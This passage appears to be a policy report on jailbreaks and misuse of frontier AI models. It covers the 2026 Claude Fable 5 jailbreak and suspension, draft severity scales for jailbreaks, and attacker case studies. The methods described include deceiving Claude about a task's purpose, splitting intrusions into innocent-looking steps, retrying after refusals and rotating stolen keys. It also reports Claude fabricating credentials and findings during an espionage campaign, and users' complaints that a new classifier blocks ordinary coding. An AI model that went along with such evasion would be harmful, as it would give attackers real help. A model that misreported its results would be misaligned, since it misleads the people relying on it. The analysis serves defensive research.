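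The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating system for cyber jailbreaks based on the same comparison. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, each jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3, for how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The score for added capability limits how far the others can raise or lower the final rating. A jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline gets 0 for capability if they could buy the same service on the black market, however little the jailbreak cost to find. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against using the draft before then.

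## How serious was the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak?

The cost of a jailbreak may not indicate how much it yields. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how much one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 had yielded, and all of the model's customers lost access for 19 days.

### From launch to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

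Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). However, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, agentic tasks within days, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model, cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

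Researchers at Amazon then found another way past the safeguards. According to Schneider (2026) in the ChinaTalk podcast *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned someone in the Trump administration about it on Thursday 11 June. The next afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that prohibited it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy seen by Bloomberg.

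*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, called the step unprecedented. Schneider's guest Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says the Biden administration had also regulated exports of models, although the Trump administration doesn't enforce those rules. But the Biden administration generally exempted foreigners living in the United States from its controls on emerging technology, while Lutnick's letter covered them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

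Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The order did not fit Amazon's finding well. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, which gave no new evidence about Mythos 5, yet the order covered both models, and the one with fewer safeguards came back first. The government was probably worried about who could access the underlying model as well as about this jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required,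 according to S&P Global (2026).

### Two accounts of the finding

Anthropic, which reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, said the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic called the finding narrow. It said a demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government had given it only verbal evidence, though Anthropic had also read a report that it believed was behind the order. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a similar weakness, no developer could release a new frontier model. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic mentioned only in its account of 30 June. Anthropic may have learned about the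 code after 12 June, but its first description made the finding sound less serious than its second did.

According to CNAS, the administration said that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a credible problem. CNAS's chronology is closer to the government's version than to Anthropic's. CNAS says the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. It also says that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had reportedly jailbroken the model, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one report of a jailbreak.

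Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as a fix. Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but he could have done so and still been willing to repair it. By Schneider's chronology, only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter, while the repair took more than two weeks. If officials wanted the problem gone by the weekend, withdrawal was probably the only way. McGuire said that whether the problem needed fixing within half a day depends on how bad it was, which he didn't know.

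The two sides were also already on bad terms. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This is a reason not to treat the order as evidence that the jailbreak was severe, though it doesn't show that the order was a pretext.

The lifting of the order isn't evidence that the jailbreak was trivial either. According to DW, Lutnick's letter, seen by Reuters, tied the decision to commitments from Anthropic, including a promise to detect and address security risks proactively. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes an earlier letter that mentioned a commitment to work with the government on standards for assessing models' security. In public, Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump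 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a technology reaching people the controls are meant to exclude. "Now" implies that the risk had fallen, but the announcement gives no measure of how high it had been.

The Commerce Department's own AI testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the testers thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had got past, though strong safeguards can still have a weak spot.

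### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's best argument is that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities when it gave them the tasks from Amazon's report. All eight models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

If so, an attacker gained nothing from these answers. Including Kimi K2.7 strengthens the point because it is an open-weight model, which no government order can recall. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine accepts the comparison and calls the jailbreak minor at most, but admits that it knows very little about the specifics.

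However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It didn't say in its post how many attempts each model needed, or whether the weaker models had to search as much code as Fable 5 did. Spotting a flaw in a short, preselected passage is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. If the vulnerabilities were already public, some models may also have read about them in training, in which case the test measured memory as well as skill.

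A more basic problem is that the comparison covers only the flaws researchers found with the jailbreak, while the danger depends on what it could have helped them find. A search that will turn up a hard flaw starts out much like one that will turn up an easy flaw. Amazon's researchers may have found only easy flaws because the jailbreak let them find nothing harder, or because they didn't look any further.

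Testing the jailbroken Fable 5 on difficult vulnerabilities would show how serious the jailbreak was. Suppose testers collect 50, of which Mythos 5 finds 40 and the best rival model finds 10. If the jailbroken Fable 5 finds 12, the jailbreak gives an attacker almost nothing that the rival model wouldn't, but if it finds 35, the jailbreak has released most of the ability that the safeguards exist to contain. Amazon's report is like finding a few of the 10 vulnerabilities that the rival can also find, which we would see in either case.

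Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5. It may have run a test like this during its two weeks of work with Amazon and the government, but it has not published one. There is also some reason to expect a low number, because Fable 5's classifiers check answers as well as requests and might have stopped a more dangerous answer even after letting the request through.

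The exploit code is harder to dismiss than the vulnerabilities under Anthropic's own rules. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It classed finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk work, which the classifiers often block only as a precaution, and exploit development as high-risk work, which the classifiers should block. A short demonstration may fall well short of a working attack tool, and if Haiku 4.5 can write it, it did no harm. Still, Anthropic had described the episode as routine defensive work in the safety margin, and at least one of the answers seems to have gone beyond that margin.

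The answers in Amazon's report were therefore probably of low severity, but the technique may have been capable of producing something worse. An attacker who learned of it in the days after the launch could have tried it on harder targets, though Anthropic was keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate such attempts.

### What the repair bought

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. These claims cover only that technique, so a new method, or a sufficiently altered version of the old one, could succeed more often. Anthropic hasn't published a success rate for variations.

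Opus 4.8 answers the requests that are blocked on Fable 5. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code, so someone who tries Amazon's technique today might get much the same answer from the weaker model. That is consistent with Anthropic's aim of withholding only what Fable 5 can do and other models can't. But it means that, even with a 99% block rate, some attackers whose requests are blocked may still get useful help.

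The new classifier introduced as a repair flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about excessive blocking even before the suspension. Within days of the model's return, some said it had become worse, with tighter limits on coding and refusals of basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The biology complaints probably have another cause, since Fable 5 had blocked most biology questions from the start. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work, but it didn't say how much more often the new classifier flags harmless requests.

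Whether the repair was worthwhile depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which is disputed. If the technique could have exposed harder vulnerabilities, preventing that was worth a few more interrupted debugging sessions. But if Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the repair inconvenienced many programmers and hardly improved security, though it did satisfy the government.

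### A scale for the next one

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks, and proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws.

The proposal's four criteria are much the same as those in the Frontier Model Forum's later draft. The first is capability gain, which is what the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has.

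Breadth also matters because most attacks have several steps. An intruder may have to break in, gain control of more machines and get the data out unnoticed. If a jailbreak helps with only one of these steps, the intruder has to do the others without the model's help.

The other two ratings measure how easily someone can turn the jailbreak into a working attack and how easily they can obtain it. These affect how many attackers can use it, and how soon. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find and many skilled retries to use may stay with a few experts, but one that works the first time and is already on a public forum could reach thousands of people before the provider responds.

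Anthropic's July draft turns the four scores into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at level 0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak had revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, even if the technique was narrow or unreliable.

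The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

On this scale, the dispute over Fable 5 is almost entirely about capability gain. Techzine considers the jailbreak trivial, so it would probably score high for ease of use and discovery, and it worked on more than one vulnerability. But these factors raise the rating only if the capability gain is above zero. The rating therefore depends on Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models.

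CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run that comparison as part of a permanent process. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and match the response to the result, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. CNAS's four criteria overlap with Anthropic's but leave out ease of use and add depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a conversation or a long agentic task.

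The Frontier Model Forum's version is still out for comment and not yet meant for use. Tom's Hardware found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's but could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, contributed to it.

| What it rates | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of uses | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
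| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Not rated |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Length of task it works for | Not rated | Not rated | Depth |

The Forum gives the top score for capability gain when a jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. In the invented test, finding 35 of the 50 vulnerabilities would come close to that, while finding 12 would score near zero. A zero means that the provider can deal with the jailbreak through its usual policies, but the Forum stresses that such a jailbreak isn't necessarily harmless.

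Both drafts measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond the tools available at the time, so its rating can fall even if nobody fixes it. Those tools include other AI models, some with weaker safeguards. If one developer sells a powerful model that is easy to jailbreak, similar jailbreaks of its competitors' models get lower ratings. This approach is a fair measure of what one more jailbreak adds for an attacker, but a poor guide to whether developers as a group are protecting their models well enough.

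A rating system also needs people to report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers lack effective ways to do this, and cites the Fable 5 shutdown as a case where even an alleged narrow jailbreak had large consequences. The chief executive of Amazon, an Anthropic partner, could phone the administration, but independent researchers mostly depend on the provider's own reporting programme. Anthropic opened one for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 only after the suspension.

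## What have real attackers done with closed models?

The people known to have got past Fable 5's safeguards were researchers who reported what they found. Attackers keep quiet, so the public learns about them mostly from the companies whose models they misuse. To judge a case, we need to know how the attacker got access, which safeguard failed, what the model contributed and how the misuse came to light, but few published accounts cover all four.

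### Storm-2139

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for selling stolen access to AI services together with a way past the safeguards. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public sources and used them to enter those customers' AI service accounts. They then altered what the services could do and resold access. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* reports that buyers also got detailed instructions for making forbidden images.

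Using stolen accounts would have got the group past any identity check, and any suspicion about its requests would have fallen first on the customers who owned the accounts.

The buyers needed little skill, because they could get forbidden images without stealing a credential or finding a jailbreak. Information Security Buzz, a security news site, describes three tiers, in which creators wrote the tools, providers distributed them and users made the images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* mentions misogynistic images, non-consensual intimate images of celebrities and other sexual material. The group made them with Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. A single image can harm its victim, so a safeguard that only slows attackers down protects less here than it would against a long weapons project.

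Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Virginia in December 2024 against ten people it had not yet identified. In February 2025 it amended the complaint to name four alleged developers of the tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft was preparing criminal referrals to American and foreign authorities. A complaint contains only the plaintiff's side and a referral is only a request for prosecutors to act, so neither shows that a court punished anyone or that the group's customers lost access for long.

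### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that ran largely through Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

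The report doesn't explain how the group obtained its accounts, so we can't tell from this case whether relays played a part. Refusal training clearly failed. The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and their software split each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the person needed five to twenty minutes. The human share of the working time in these examples was therefore between 1% and 14%.

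The true share may have been larger, because Anthropic's records wouldn't show work done outside Claude, such as an operator testing a stolen password by hand. The operators had a lot to check, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery.

The 80–90% figure doesn't measure uplift either. The group relied mostly on standard open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which hackers could already automate. Claude added labour and judgement, since it could choose the next tool, read the results and work on several intrusions at once. A state service could have hired people to do much of this, so it probably gained more in speed and cost savings than in ability. A lone criminal with the same setup might gain much more.

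Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. A slower campaign might have gone unnoticed for longer, but the group would have lost some of the speed that made Claude useful.

Outsiders can check little of this account. The report names no victims and contains no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that other organisations could look for in their own networks. Readers therefore have to take Anthropic's word for the attribution to China and the number of successful intrusions. Anthropic's September 2026 report does publish indicators for several operations, so withholding them wasn't always necessary.

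### Extortion in 2025

A few months before GTG-1002, another attacker used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it. Anthropic described the case in August 2025 as a large-scale extortion operation. According to CoinGeek, a digital currency news site, the attacker targeted 17 organisations in healthcare, emergency services, government and religion. The attacker got into victims' networks through compromised VPNs. People directed the work much more closely than GTG-1002's operators did. Anthropic identified the operation in June, after its safeguards had failed to prevent it.

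The same August report covers a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had generated. His case is a better example of uplift than GTG-1002, because he probably couldn't have written the ransomware himself.

CoinGeek also reports that a Cambridge team studied underground forums and did not find the extortion pattern among criminals more widely. Forum users often asked for free access to AI hacking tools but rarely discussed whether the tools were useful. The study is weak evidence about the most skilled criminals, who have no reason to advertise a method that works, but it suggests that the extortion campaign was far from typical in 2025.

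### Stolen keys and lone operators in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several operations that ran on API keys stolen from its customers, so the thieves' activity appeared under the customers' names. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, took AI keys from the companies they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

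According to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The activist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. That is probably a better success rate than GTG-1002's, although a party website tends to be easier to break into than a government agency.

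Other attackers used their own accounts. Those running influence operations hid their location by using VPNs and foreign phone numbers and by switching accounts. They also used third-party services that masked their IP address. Some of these services may have been relays, but Anthropic's summary doesn't give a number.

Anthropic concludes from cases like these that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop summarised the finding as the end of the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. There is good evidence of how much one person can do. The activist built a search engine for looking up members of a political movement by name, and loaded it with tens of millions of stolen records. A project like that would probably have needed a team in the past.

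The evidence about skill is weaker. The activist wrote a custom scanner to find exposed keys. In a separate espionage operation, two of the Chinese-speaking operators were undergraduates studying computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company. These people had less experience than a state hacking team, but they were not novices. Their cases show how much a competent individual can now do, but they don't show that anyone can do it.

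Anthropic also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. But the activist it describes used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, to take over at least four sites. Claude helped develop and debug the exploit. The general type of flaw was familiar, but a defender who had patched only known weaknesses would still have been exposed.

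Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the nine months that the report covers. The attackers used weaker Claude models. This might mean that Fable 5's stronger classifiers work, but the model was on sale for only about two of those months. Many attackers also didn't need it, since the weaker models already did what they wanted.

The report's biology cases may matter more, because the possible harm is greater. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the people involved as scientific researchers. Anthropic calls the category "biological misuse", which is broader than weapons development. If the newspaper is right, these people were not the novices Sharma and colleagues had in mind, and their profession gave them a plausible reason to ask about biology.

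Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which gives a wider view than selected case studies. A law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3% of the banned accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Malware development is relatively easy for a classifier to recognise, so attackers who used Claude for translation or for sorting stolen documents may have been harder to catch and may be underrepresented among the 832.

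### Ordinary requests with a hidden purpose

Someone who wants working malware has to get past a model that should refuse, but influence operations and surveillance often consist of ordinary tasks that don't require this, such as rewriting 20 news articles. Such a request looks the same whether it comes from a publisher or a propagandist.

A French advertising agency, for example, used one Claude account to write and rewrite articles for about 70 invented news sites, according to Anthropic. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and changed its political position from one audience to the next. No single article would have revealed this, but Anthropic could link the operation to one account because the sites shared hosting and the requests followed a standard format. Claude made the articles easier to produce, but most of them attracted hardly any readers.

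OpenAI's *Operation “Helgoland Bite”* (2025) describes a similar difficulty. Accounts that appeared to come from Russia had ChatGPT write German political texts about the 2025 election, NATO and the United States. Many Germans write such texts honestly. OpenAI confirmed the deception by finding the material outside its own service, in a channel on the messaging app Telegram.

Many operations mix ordinary requests with openly harmful ones. In four of Anthropic's cases from 2026, Claude refused the most blatant requests, and the attackers still got a lot of help:

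| Operation | What Claude refused | What the attackers got |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts tied to Chinese local police and security bodies | A weekly report for suppressing unrest | On a further attempt, guidance that named ten private citizens as targets |
| Units linked to Iranian security agencies | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Code for surveillance tools, including a malicious browser extension |
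| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | Daily political content, and a version of the story that cited anonymous sources |
| China-based operation against Uyghurs in Syria | Covert interrogation and large-scale creation of false identities | Translation and live advice during attempts to recruit people |

Only the Chinese police case is clearly a jailbreak, because Claude first refused the task and then did much the same thing. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards were uneven there, since in a related case Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Better training and classifiers could help in both cases.

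The Iranian case is partly a failure to recognize harmful requests. Some of the software the units requested, such as a phishing page for collecting national identity numbers, is hard to justify whoever asks for it, and a classifier could learn to flag it. Other requests, such as web pages for a case-management system, resemble ordinary office software, and blocking requests like those would produce an enormous number of false positives.

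In the Central African case, most of the content looked like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic found the account only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. The group knew that Wagner had created and funded the radio station, and it could help identify the people behind it.

GTG-1002 falls somewhere between these kinds of misuse. Claude would presumably have refused a direct request to break into a government agency, but each piece of the work could pass as normal security testing.

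### When detection comes too late

A ban helps the victim only if it comes before the damage. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the provider has a month to respond, which assumes that the attacker's project is slow. The ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Someone working at that speed could attack many companies during the three weeks that the stolen AI key worked.

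Attackers sometimes finish building a tool before they lose access to the model. Anthropic banned a subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Mali's capital, who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a dossier on a phone number without a warrant. It runs on the agency's own computers with a local AI model, so the ban ended Claude's engineering help but did not affect the platform. Anthropic acknowledges this, which makes its account more candid than the usual company announcement of having "disrupted" an operation.

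A provider may also detect a dangerous person without preventing what that person does elsewhere. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned an account linked to the killer eight months before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. The family of a gravely injured girl is suing OpenAI for failing to tell the police about the killer's activity on ChatGPT. The ban doesn't show that the chatbot helped plan the shooting. But the case shouldn't count as a success for monitoring, because the shooting still happened after OpenAI found and closed the account.

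### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

The best evidence of misuse that doesn't rely on an AI provider's own reporting comes from Nigeria. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a report on AI use by Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency with two main factions. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said both factions used several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

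Access seems to have been easy. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that contacts in the Islamic State, the international movement to which one faction belongs, supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions. Dedicated teams of five to 20 people managed the accounts. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed their questions to commanders or to the teams. A provider would therefore have seen a few accounts used on behalf of many people, and someone outside Nigeria may have paid for the accounts.

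Researchers cited by DW found other supporters of extremist groups sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

The safeguards had some effect. The chatbots refused certain questions about weapons and attacks, but former members described the refusals as a nuisance they could manage. Trained users misled the models about their purpose, asked outside trainers for help or tried another model, and changed accounts if one was blocked or became risky. In a passage of the report that ADF Magazine quotes, Juelich writes only that users circumvented "some safeguards."

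Much of what the fighters wanted needed no jailbreak. They asked about vehicle repair, logistics and how to get motorcycles over defensive trenches. They also used AI to identify captured equipment and to review attacks afterwards. But according to the accounts, they also got help with designing explosives, which providers try to block.

Former members credited AI with stronger bombs and better tactics. One said the group had learned to send 20 fighters where it had once sent 200 and lost 60. The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI made possible any attack that could not have happened otherwise. AI's contribution would be hard to measure because the laptops arrived with foreign instructors from a movement with long experience of war, so a fighter who saw results improve after the training couldn't easily tell whether the chatbot or the instructors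 were responsible.

The interviews have other limits. The 27 interviewees had left the armed group and were not a random sample of its members, and those who never joined an AI team may have been repeating what others told them. The interviewees' memories also cannot establish which model gave which answer. They mentioned DeepSeek as well, so some of the help may have come from an open-weight model.

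It is also unclear how well the findings apply to current models. ASIS dates the use mainly to 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, but Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The later dates are more plausible, because Small Wars Journal may have given the dates of the events discussed in the interviews, not of the interviews themselves. Either way, most of the use came before the stronger classifiers of 2026, and Juelich did not test whether the same methods would work now.

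Later accounts leave out some of this caution. ASIS writes that the findings indicate uplift. The OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026) asserts that AI "directly improved" the group's capabilities. It is an AI-generated entry in an incident database and does not represent the organisation's official views. Anyone who counts entries in that database as evidence of uplift would be including a result that the study never claimed.

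The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* also covers the study, which found that the group's use of AI remained conventional, even though some former members were open to weapons that cause mass casualties. That fits the forecast in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, that AI will add to terrorists' abilities gradually and not transform them. Even a gradual gain can help terrorists kill people. The study's important finding for safeguards is that an organised group kept getting useful answers for a long time with paid accounts, some training and persistence.

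The Washington Examiner asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment. Both described their safeguards, but in the replies the Examiner reported, neither said whether it had noticed these accounts.

### What the caught cases leave out

Providers can publish only the misuse they find. The 832 banned accounts would be about 92% of the total if 900 accounts had been misused for hacking, but less than 2% if 50,000 had been. The company can only estimate the total, and nobody outside it can tell which figure is closer.

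Detection also skews the sample of known attackers, because clumsy ones are easier to catch. Suppose 900 clumsy attackers and 100 careful ones use a model, and the provider catches and bans 90% of the clumsy and 10% of the careful. It bans 810 clumsy attackers and 10 careful ones, so only about 1% of those banned are careful. But 90 of each kind remain, so half the attackers still using the model are careful. A provider that judged them by the attackers it had banned would badly underestimate how careful they are.

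Published case studies add the opposite bias. Staff at AI companies choose the most striking operations they have caught, so a few careful attackers might fill the whole report. Readers would then think that most misuse is sophisticated, even if most of the banned accounts belonged to amateurs. Anthropic warns that its cases are not typical, but headlines about them seldom include that warning.

A rise in published cases does not necessarily mean more misuse. A provider may have gained users, hired more investigators, or started to look for a kind of misuse it had ignored.

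Providers have commercial reasons to describe their monitoring as effective and their models as powerful, and reporting a foiled state attack lets them do both. That doesn't justify dismissing their reports, which also include embarrassing admissions, such as Claude's failure to refuse the Iranian surveillance work.

Outside records have different gaps. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, keeps a tracker of more than 30 public cases of terrorists and violent extremists exploiting AI. Cases usually become public because of an attack, an arrest or somebody talking. The organisation also tested AI models with prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, and the models refused 57% of them, according to ASIS. This rate measures how models answered a chosen set of prompts, not how often real attackers succeed, since attackers can try again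 after a refusal.

Comparing Anthropic's bans with the findings of independent investigators could produce a rough detection rate. If the investigators identified 20 influence operations that had used Claude, and Anthropic had already banned five of them, its monitoring would probably be catching about a quarter of operations of that kind. The estimate would still leave out operations that both Anthropic and the investigators tend to miss. The Central African case is only one case, and it would count as a miss for Anthropic because the investigators found the operation first.

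A proper comparison would require companies, intelligence agencies and researchers to share what they know. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert whom the Washington Examiner interviewed, points out that companies have records of suspicious users, intelligence agencies have classified reports, and researchers such as Juelich have interviews. If Anthropic or OpenAI could match the Nigerian accounts to their records, they could find out how many they had banned before July 2026 and how long each had lasted.

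## Do other models make the safeguards pointless?

Some of the former Boko Haram members Juelich interviewed said that when one chatbot refused, the group tried another. If every attacker can do this, strict safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT only lead attackers to use other models. The public's protection then depends on whichever model has the weakest safeguards among those capable of helping with the attack.

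Some of these weaker alternatives are closed models. FAR.AI could jailbreak Grok 4.5 for an average of $58, but xAI can still fix Grok's safeguards or ban the attacker. Once an attacker has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can fix the safeguards on that copy or cut off the attacker's access to it.

Open-weight models also have weak safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but none of ten exploit-development tasks. CAISI adds that anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can remove its refusals.

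These models can also be cheap. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices. But a developer can see what attackers do on its own service, just as Anthropic can. To stay private, an attacker has to run the model himself, and CAISI needed data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. Models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An attacker working alone on a gaming PC is therefore further behind the frontier than a state service with its own servers.

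The attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report kept using Claude even though they could have downloaded a Chinese model for free, so they must have thought Claude was better or more convenient. But Anthropic sees only the attackers who choose Claude, so it can't tell from its cases how many others used other models.

The weakest-model argument holds for any task that an unprotected model does well enough. Safeguards on closed models matter for the tasks that only those models can do, and the number of these tasks depends on how far ahead the closed models are.

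### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier. The scores are imprecise, and Kimi K2.6's confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3 overlaps with that of GPT-5.5, the strongest closed model of the same month apart from its Pro version.

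AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind than AISI's range in one long simulation, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking.

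In October 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate for hacking, based on GLM-5.3.

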